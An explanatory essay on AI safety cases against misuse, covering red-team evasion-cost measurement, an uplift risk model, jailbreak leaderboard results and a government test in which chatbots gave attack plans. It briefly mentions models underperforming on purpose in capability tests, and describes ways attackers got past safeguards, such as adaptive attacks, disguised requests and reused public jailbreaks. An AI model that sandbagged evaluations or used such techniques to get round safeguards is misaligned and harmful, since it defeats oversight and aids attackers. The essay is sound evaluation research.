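# AI safety claims that hold against attackers stronger than today's red teams

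## What is a safety claim about an AI system, and who is the attacker in it?

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement by its developer that the system will not cause more than a certain amount of harm when people use it. Many such claims concern misuse, such as someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a power company's computers. The developer has to show that this person will not get that help. The main evidence is usually that a team of testers tried to get such help before release and failed, or succeeded only after a lot of work. Later attackers may be more numerous than those testers, or better funded, equipped or informed, so the strength of the evidence depends on which attacker the developer had in mind and how long the claim is supposed to hold.

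### Safety cases

Some developers and government researchers want to present these claims as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) breaks a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope within which the case holds. The scope should specify attackers and dates, because a case can stop holding when the attackers change, even if the system stays the same.

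Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a leading AI model. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute say this explicitly, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called such cases an "aspirational north star". So far there are only sketches, templates, and the partial arguments that developers publish when they release a model.

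Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have also lost older industries' focus on how a system is developed. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is one step among many. They argue that in the AI literature, developers typically call a model safe because they could not find problems at the point of release. This criticism is troubling for claims about misuse, because failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety if the search was weak.

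### Safeguards and red teams

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers can stack many of them around a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers the developer controls and that users reach over the internet. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe such a stack for an imaginary developer:

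- Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- One classifier (an AI system that sorts text into harmful and harmless) reads each request before the model does, and another reads the answer before the user does.
- The developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard to come back under a new name.
- A bounty pays outsiders who report holes, and the developer retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours to close them.

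The last item differs from the others because its purpose is to keep them effective over time. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls such measures "maintenance safeguards". Real deployments use broadly similar safeguards. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring.

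Most of these safeguards are unavailable for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose developer cannot recall or update the copies. A downloaded copy retains its refusal training, but the person running it can skip the developer's classifiers and has no account to lose.

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for a single task, while a universal one works for almost any request. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious projects take many questions, so unlocking one answer doesn't help an attacker much. In the threat model behind its ASL-3 standard (a set of protections for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

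To learn how well safeguards hold, developers use a red team, a group of people or AI systems that tries to break them. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, experts on the threat first list requests that a real attacker would need answered. Each tester then tries to get as many answered as possible, and the developer records how long it took, which can later help estimate risk. Since a real attacker might try much harder than any tester, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, propose giving the red team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version of them. They also propose keeping the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

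According to SC Media, a public bounty on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. It turned up two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated red teaming, on mostly simple hacking tasks, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. These are good results, but 1,000 hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person. The bounty is strong evidence about attackers who will spend less time than that, but much weaker evidence about more persistent ones.

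### Lacking an ability and blocking it

A developer can argue in two different ways that a model will not help with a weapon. In what Shah and colleagues call an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and supports this with tests of what the model can do. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and argues that the safeguards keep people from using it.

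Only the second argument depends on the attacker's skill at breaking safeguards. If the model has no useful knowledge about making a pathogen, even the best jailbreak will extract none. The weak point of an inability case is that testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do. Buhl and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with the possibility that future models will underperform on purpose. But this is a doubt about measurement, and new jailbreaks do not increase it.

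Fable 5 relies on both arguments. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic can hardly say that the model lacks the ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which cannot reason well enough to complete them. Safety then rests on Opus 4.8's inability, but safeguards must first detect a dangerous request and send it there. An attacker who can disguise the request gets the stronger model.

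### Writing the claim out in full

A security claim needs a defined attacker before anyone can test it. If a bicycle lock's maker claims only that it is "secure" and a thief cuts through it in an hour with an angle grinder, the maker can reply that the claim didn't cover that kind of thief. Sold Secure, a British testing company, gives locks more specific ratings. A lock with its Gold rating should resist a range of attacks lasting around five minutes, according to BikeRadar's *Sold Secure bike lock ratings explained*, and the company updates its tests after asking police forces and insurers what tools thieves are using. So a Gold rating means roughly "five minutes, against the tools thieves had when we tested it", which a tester with a stopwatch and the right tools can show to be false. Without the date, a rating earned before a new cutting tool came on the market would seem to cover that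 tool as well.

A claim about an AI safeguard needs the same parts. Here is an invented one:

> Until 31 March 2027, this hosted model's refusal training, classifiers and account bans will prevent anyone with no training in biology, and less than $30,000 and three months to spend, from getting more than a tenth of the help toward a biological weapon that the model would give without safeguards.

The claim names the safeguards, the class of attacker, the most that attacker will spend, the harm, and the date the claim expires. Each part limits what the claim covers. If the developer replaces the classifier in January, the old test results no longer describe the system in use. If a foreign intelligence service breaks in, the claim still holds, because it doesn't cover intelligence services. The $30,000 figure comes from Clymer and colleagues, who define a "novice" as someone with little or no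 relevant experience and less than that sum available. The spending limit refers to the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of blocked requests answered, which can be called the evasion cost.

The choice of harm also determines how strong the other parts of the claim must be. Clymer and colleagues warn that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious damage, because the developer has no time to notice and respond.

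The date is the easiest part of a safety claim to forget, and it can strengthen or weaken the claim. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same output scores zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Severity depends on uplift, the extra risk of harm that a deployed model adds to what attackers could do without it, which changes over time.

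Official wording tends to be looser than the invented claim. The ASL-3 standard asks Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model, which the company interprets as putting "significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths to harm. The harm is clear enough and the attacker fairly clear, but the phrase gives no price or date, and after a break people could argue indefinitely about whether the obstacles had been significant. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which attackers they are considering and what they are assuming. Developers have an honest reason to be vague, because nobody knows the numbers well. Clymer and colleagues call their own risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Still, a developer who gives a rough figure with a date can turn out to be wrong and learn from it.

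### Four ways to be stronger than the red team

NIST, the US standards agency, says in draft guidance that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints. All of these can change after the red team's test, and an attacker can outdo the red team in at least four ways.

The simplest way for an attacker to be stronger is to have more money or time. These are also the easiest advantages to write into a claim, because both can be measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

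Better tools let an attacker do more with the same money. Developers already use AI systems to attack their own safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and attackers can use the same method. If next year's model can do in an afternoon what took a skilled tester a month, the same claim about "three months of effort" will cover far less than it seemed to.

Having more attackers makes a successful attack more likely, even if no individual attacker improves. Suppose each person who tries has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of everyone else. A red team of 50 would then find one in about one exercise out of 200, but a group of 100,000 curious users almost certainly would. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to rise during deployment. Even if most of them mean no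 harm, one of them could post a jailbreak that others use to cause harm.

The last way is through knowledge published since the test. A jailbreak that took months to find may take the next person only a web search. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak developed for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's discoverability score from zero to the maximum overnight. Of the four ways, this seems the most awkward for a claim that states a cost per attacker, because the red team measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, while later attackers may only need to copy it.

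### Why compare this with cryptography?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it on the way. In symmetric cryptography, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must agree on beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need by giving each person two linked keys, a public key to publish and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. When a browser connects to a bank, the two typically use public-key methods to establish the bank's identity and agree on a shared key, then switch to symmetric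 encryption because it is faster.

The two keys in public-key cryptography are mathematically linked, so it is safe only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one. For RSA, that means finding the prime factors of a very large number, which would take ordinary computers impractically long at recommended key sizes. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum mechanics to do certain calculations in far fewer steps, could factor such numbers efficiently and solve the related problems behind the other public-key systems then in wide use. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could read messages and forge signatures that depend on those systems. Symmetric cryptography is much less exposed, because the best general quantum attack on it reduces a search through N keys to about √N steps, and doubling the key length makes up for that.

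Cryptographers have spent years designing replacements for current public-key systems, although no one has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break those systems. One reason is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so a medical record that must stay private for thirty years needs protection against attackers thirty years from now. Cryptographers have therefore had to specify in numbers how strong an attacker they allow for, leave a margin beyond the best known attack, and plan replacements long before a break. Developers of AI safeguards face a similar problem with future attackers, usually over months instead of decades.

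The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. A hosted model that refused a request in 2026 disclosed nothing, and a jailbreak found in 2028 does not change that. An open-weight model is more like the recorded traffic, because anyone can download a copy today and keep it until better tools for breaking its safeguards exist.

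## How does a published safety case turn red-team effort into an estimate of risk?

A red team reports hours of work and a count of jailbreaks, but whoever decides on a release wants to know how much harm to expect. If a skilled tester needs 60 days to get past the safeguards, whether that is enough protection depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much harm they could do without the model.

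The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them (partly through outsiders), plans regular reassessments, and writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will keep meeting them. These steps are sensible, but a developer could complete them without knowing what result would be good enough. To fill this gap, the institute asked in May 2025 for a measure of safeguard strength, with a threshold for each level of risk.

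Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at the Institute, published their example safety case the same month to supply that part. The case is written for an imaginary developer, so it shows how to make the argument but is not evidence about any real model. The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured in deaths or dollars a year, for example. Tests have already found that the model would be useful to an attacker without safeguards, so the developer cannot make an inability case.

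The developer sets the threshold by translating a phrase such as "high risk" in its own safety framework into a number. According to Feakins and colleagues, British industry follows a stricter rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so whoever owns the risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under that rule, getting below a threshold would not be enough if another improvement would take little effort.

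### Measuring the evasion cost

The harmful requests that experts draw up should cover every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards never see these requests, since they might tune the safeguards to those particular ones. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to show that the safeguards block the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals.

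Red-team members can reword a request, split it up, or start with whichever request looks easiest. Real attackers have less freedom because they need the answers in a workable order, so the test is harder on the safeguards than real use would be. Each answer gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as much help as the model would give with no safeguards).

Clymer and colleagues hide the correct answers from testers but let them guess again without penalty, which is a compromise between realism and caution. Real attackers don't know the answers in advance, and a wrong one can set their project back, so the most realistic test would hide the answers and penalise wrong submissions heavily. The most cautious test would reveal the answers so that testers can see where the model is misleading them.

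Testers might not try very hard if they get bored or own shares in a company that wants to release its model. The paper's imaginary developer therefore hires contractors with no equity, pays them a wage plus a bonus for breaking things, and drops those who do much worse than their peers. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty that pays only for results.

The test produces one evasion-cost curve per tester, which plots requests answered against time spent getting past the safeguards. The curve's shape matters as well as its height. If it stays flat for 50 hours and then rises sharply, the tester found a universal jailbreak, so the first answer took a long time and the rest took almost none. A slow, steady climb means that every request took new work. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates them to efforts longer than anyone tested. Clymer and colleagues concede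 that this extrapolation is difficult, which is one reason they prefer continuous testing.

### Testing bans and patches separately

Banning testers' accounts makes the results noisy, because testers who keep losing accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. So in the main test, instead of banning testers, the system notifies them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If it takes two days, the penalty is two days per ban. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

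If the developer patched only once a day, a tester with a new universal jailbreak could get through the whole request set in an afternoon, before any patch arrived. A real novice, busy with the rest of the project, could use only a few answers that day and might find the jailbreak gone the next morning. Experts estimate that a novice can use three answers a day. To make the test comparable to real misuse, the developer therefore patches during the test after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

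If testers find too few jailbreaks to show whether patching works, the developer can make variations of one jailbreak, give each to a different tester, and see how often the patch stops them.

### The uplift model

The next step converts evasion cost into uplift, by comparing the risk in a world without the assistant with the risk in a world that has the guarded one. In slightly simplified notation:

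> U = R₂ − R₀
>
> R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt
>
> R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt
>
> p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the uplift, R₀ the yearly risk with no assistant, and R₂ the yearly risk with the guarded assistant.
- a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D the expected damage from each success.
- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt, and f(t) describes how likely attackers are to spend each amount of time.
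- p₀(t), p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the chances of success after time t with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded one.
- r is the number of requests answered, and Q the number an attacker would get through per day without safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r answers. It varies between attackers, so the full model treats it as a range of values with probabilities.

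Each integral runs over all values of t from zero upward, averaging the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage.

In the last formula, getting r answers from an unguarded model takes r/Q days, and safeguards add E(r) days. An attacker who persists gets the same answers and the same chance of success, but later. In this calculation, safeguards therefore reduce risk only by making people give up before they get that far.

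The formula for R₀ above uses p₀ where the published one has p₁. The p₁ must be a misprint, because the definitions just before the published formula introduce p₀ for this purpose. The printed version would also make every guarded assistant appear harmless, however weak its safeguards. It would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, and since safeguards can only slow an attacker down, the uplift could never be positive.

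Developers often have not measured the baseline, p₀. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team exercises rarely test what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The exercises also tend to end once harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have acted on it. A developer in that position has measured E(r) but must guess most of the other inputs to the risk estimate.

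### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack. Each needs 40 answers and can use two a day, so an attempt takes 20 days with an unguarded model. An attacker has a 0.1 chance of success with all 40 answers and no chance with fewer. Nobody succeeds without the assistant, so R₀ is zero and all the risk counts as uplift. Half the attackers would spend at least 20 days on the project, 40% at least 26, and 5% at least 80.

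| Situation | Days evading safeguards | Total days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 20 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Evasion cost as the red team measured it | 60 | 80 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Stronger attackers | 6 | 26 | 40% | 0.4 |

The last column multiplies ten attempts by the share of attackers who persist and by 0.1. With no safeguards, the developer should expect one success every two years. Safeguards that take attackers 60 days to get past reduce that to one every 20 years. If attackers can get past the same safeguards in 6 days, most of that protection is lost and the rate rises to one every two and a half years.

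The last row assumes that all ten attackers have improved, as they might if somebody published a jailbreak. If only one of the ten had the faster method, the expected number of successes would be 0.085, less than double the original estimate. So in this example, a jailbreak that everyone can copy is far worse than one unusually good attacker, unless that attacker could also do much more damage.

The red team supplied only the 60 days. The 5% came from experts guessing how patient people who want to commit mass murder would be, and such people are hard to survey. If the true figure were 20%, the risk with safeguards would be 0.2 successes a year, four times the estimate, even with the same red-team results.

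### The tree of claims

Clymer and colleagues fit all this into a tree, in which the lower claims together support the ones above. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above the threshold.
  - It could only do so by helping novices along one particular route.
  - With safeguards and policies in place, its help along that route stays below the threshold.
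    - The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise toward the threshold.
    - The tests put an upper limit on risk for the coming month.
    - That limit is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The claim about the tests depends on several other claims. The set of requests must be representative, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than those in use. Red-team members must be more competent on average than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives. The model must also behave the same way in tests as in deployment. The safety case also includes lower-level claims that any errors in the ban tests and the uplift model overstate the risk.

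This layout is useful because a sceptic has to say which claim is wrong. It also shows how many claims must hold. Someone who is 95% confident in each of ten necessary claims, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 60% confident in all of them together. In many branches, the evidence at the bottom is just "expert assessment".

### After release

Clymer and colleagues do not expect the first estimate to last, because far more people look for vulnerabilities after release than before it. The red team therefore keeps working as long as the model is available. It watches social media for new methods and can buy jailbreaks on black markets with a budget like a novice's. When its results move the forecast toward the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

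The paper simulates many deployments to test whether a one-month response is fast enough. Simulated attackers start at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are already partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unguarded model. Risk rises gradually because a novice needs time to succeed even with an unguarded model. In the published run, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response leaves two months to spare.

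Those three months depend on example settings. In the worked example above, an attacker with a universal jailbreak needs only 20 days, so the rate of successes would return to the unguarded level before a one-month deadline passed. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary placeholder and say a developer should choose a figure that suits the threat. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how often people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is in the news.

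In the tree, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote describes it as covering the time to notice the risk as well as to fix it. The starting point makes a large difference if an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret. Under the tree's definition, the month might never start, because nobody at the company would know about the jailbreak.

### Where a stronger attacker breaks the argument

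The calculation covers only novices with less than $30,000. It leaves out trained virologists and groups with a million dollars, and the number a excludes their attempts. The safety case's justification for leaving them out is the claim that the model adds dangerous risk only by helping novices. Experts support that claim by judging tests of what the model can do, so a more capable model could make it false without anyone breaking a safeguard. Because of the budget limit, the developer buys black-market jailbreaks only when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. A jailbreak on sale for $200,000 could therefore stay out of the tests, and a richer attacker could buy it.

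The skill assumption requires only that red-team members be better than novices on average, so the best user in a much larger crowd may still beat all of them. Continuous testing addresses this reasonably well once that user's jailbreak is public. It also helps when novices get better tools, because testers may use any AI system that novices can. But better tools make a curve measured last year out of date, so someone has to measure it again.

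It is harder to allow for attackers who have tools the red team lacks. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it may in future face attackers more sophisticated than its bounty and other tests can simulate. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an automated red-teaming system that took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human bounty entries, which had taken weeks to months. An estimate of how many working days a person needs to evade the safeguards is of little use in judging the risk from an attacker with a similar system.

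The argument depends on harms being slow. An attempt in the model lasts more than two weeks, and attackers can use only a fixed number of answers a day. An attacker who knew all the questions beforehand could collect the answers on the first day and read them after the patch. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open question. They also warn that when there are many routes to harm, as with malware, it is hard to write a request set that represents them all.

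The forecast covers only about a month ahead, which limits how much future attackers can weaken the argument. The developer claims that it will keep looking for stronger attacks and react in time, not that its safeguards will resist the attackers of 2028. The argument therefore depends on the company's conduct as much as on its safeguards, and it requires a model that the company can still change or withdraw. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of scope.

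The paper acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are false. Its remedy is to choose values that overstate the risk, but it notes that a developer that does this everywhere will keep "crying wolf" and burden itself unnecessarily. It also advises caution about conclusions that depend heavily on details of the uplift model. That advice applies to the worked example, where changing one guess quadrupled the result.

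### Real cases and their critics

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report, also from May 2025, has some of the same parts. It starts from a threat model, sets out a safeguards plan, and treats universal jailbreaks as the main concern. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is closer still to the idea of searching constantly and reacting quickly. For models under ASL-3 protections, it examines the threat from highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known, and gives evidence on how available they are and how Anthropic deals with them. A developer can track public jailbreaks without guessing how long attackers will keep trying, but needs some other argument to cover secret ones.

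Some critics doubt that safety cases are the right format. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt predicts that pressure to produce safety cases will mostly yield bad ones, and that employees who have to argue for safety will be less likely to look for evidence of danger. Greenblatt would still have developers attempt a safety case within a broader risk report, where others can criticise it. Feakins and colleagues see this as an old worry in safety engineering about "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision already made. The uplift model could serve that purpose too, because a developer can adjust its many uncertain inputs to get the answer it wants, though it has to write those inputs down.

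Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own commitments, and with the observation that nobody outside the company is likely to be able and willing to remove them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how this claim failed in practice. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped the attackers in Anthropic's own threat model. Those attackers would not have needed a jailbreak, and a red team testing the normal product could have perfectly measured the effort needed to evade its safeguards without learning anything about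 this route.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers release models so quickly that safeguards are hard to evaluate under realistic conditions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, adds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. GovAI recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the developers reassess those safeguards after new findings. It also recommends separately judging each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If Anthropic had applied that rule to its internal platforms as well as its products, it would have had to judge the contractors' unfiltered access separately.

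## How do safeguards fare against attackers stronger than the red team?

Outside testers have bypassed the safeguards of most of the leading AI models on which they have published results. The effort they needed ranged from fifteen minutes for one person to thousands of hours for a crowd. None of them had the money or tools that an attacker might have in a few years. But testers of different strengths have sometimes attacked the same or similar safeguards, and comparing their results gives some idea of how much protection is lost as attackers improve.

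### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built 1,500 attacks from 67 jailbreak components, most of which came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring components that had worked before.

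The attacks had to get answers to harmful requests in five fields, with 72 requests in each: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If an attack worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on the full set. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

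| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Anyone else would have to build something like it first, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

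The two middle columns show how much an attacker's experience matters. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were under 2% and 46%. Both searches used the same components. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, and someone who did would probably do better.

For these two models, the weaker attacker's random attacks often worked in nearly the same fields as the expert's attacks (the rank correlation was 0.93). A developer could therefore use an inexpensive automated search to learn where a skilled attacker is likely to succeed. But this only helps if the search finds attacks that work, and for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it found none.

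Many jailbreaks could exist despite those two zeros. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the possible attacks work. But the components allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of that is more than 300,000. The $14,000 in the table is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker searching this way would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000. To cover that budget, even for these simple attacks, FAR.AI would have had to run roughly twice as many and still find nothing.

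The scoring probably made every model look somewhat harder to jailbreak than it was. An AI system judged the answers, and when the researchers compared 600 of its verdicts with human verdicts, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, too low to count as universal. However, the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

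Results for one version of a model also don't reliably predict results for the next. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more, so testing only biology would have overstated the improvement.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight Chinese model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026, was much easier to break than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused every harmful request the testers made openly, but the three jailbreaks they tried succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every field, according to *Security Stress Test*. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest, the public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked every time.

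The two slower attacks gained the testers nothing, because the free public jailbreak had already removed all of the model's protection. An attacker with a large budget would have had no advantage over someone who had found that jailbreak on social media. The jailbreaks also did not make the model noticeably worse at biology, chemistry or coding. Copies of the model that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable to the public jailbreak.

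### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out attackers who keep adjusting their attacks based on a model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks because of the cost of the many extra queries they require. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, so the omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, acknowledges that it deliberately did not run the hardest possible test.

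FAR.AI's research page, *Model Evaluation*, reports that in an earlier experiment in 2025, conventional attacks had a 0% success rate against several layers of filters, while an attack designed for such filters succeeded 71% of the time. The 0% figure was accurate, but only for attackers who were not trying to beat those particular filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result across twelve published defences. Adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

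AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, to help with cyberattacks.

### A covert government test

People can also adapt by hand. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026 and made public in November, reports that all four chatbots gave the investigators feasible information for planning an attack. Two of the plans involved homemade bombs and two targeted the electricity grid. The investigators got each plan in less than 12 hours.

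*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes investigators who used ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts, some from academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. Then they improvised, using well-known techniques and responding to what each chatbot had told them. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours without a result, but never needed even 12. Afterwards they checked the chatbots' information with specialists, including a bomb squad commander, though safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

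The investigators would have reported that all four sets of safeguards worked if they had stopped after the prepared prompts, but they reversed that result with a few more hours of effort.

However, this was a small test. GAO ran it once on each chatbot and did not reveal which one produced which plan, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, and Claude Fable 5 came out only in June. The plans also did not involve biological weapons or hacking, the two areas where Timm and colleagues think developers have worked hardest on safeguards. GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That speedup is a kind of uplift, but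 it is hard to convert into expected deaths.

GAO's results don't necessarily contradict those of FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak for explosives on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 a few months later. A universal jailbreak has to work on 54 of the 72 requests in a field, whereas GAO needed one usable plan. GAO's investigators could also respond to what the chatbots told them, which FAR.AI's attacks could not do. The companies may also have tightened their safeguards in between. The published results don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

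OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and told GAO that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still judged the information good enough to plan an attack. The share of bad responses is therefore a poor measure of safety when an attacker can combine the useful parts of a long conversation. Clymer and colleagues' approach, which measures how much of the necessary help an attacker collects, suits this situation better.

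Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended, too late to stop them. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the day after the test, although GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Bans work against a novice who has to return for weeks, but they don't stop someone who needs only a single plan and can save it before being banned.

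### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and records how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. This makes its testing more useful for tracking safeguards over several years than FAR.AI's leaderboard or GAO's test, neither of which shows change over that period. The institute's latest figures are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies says that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold.

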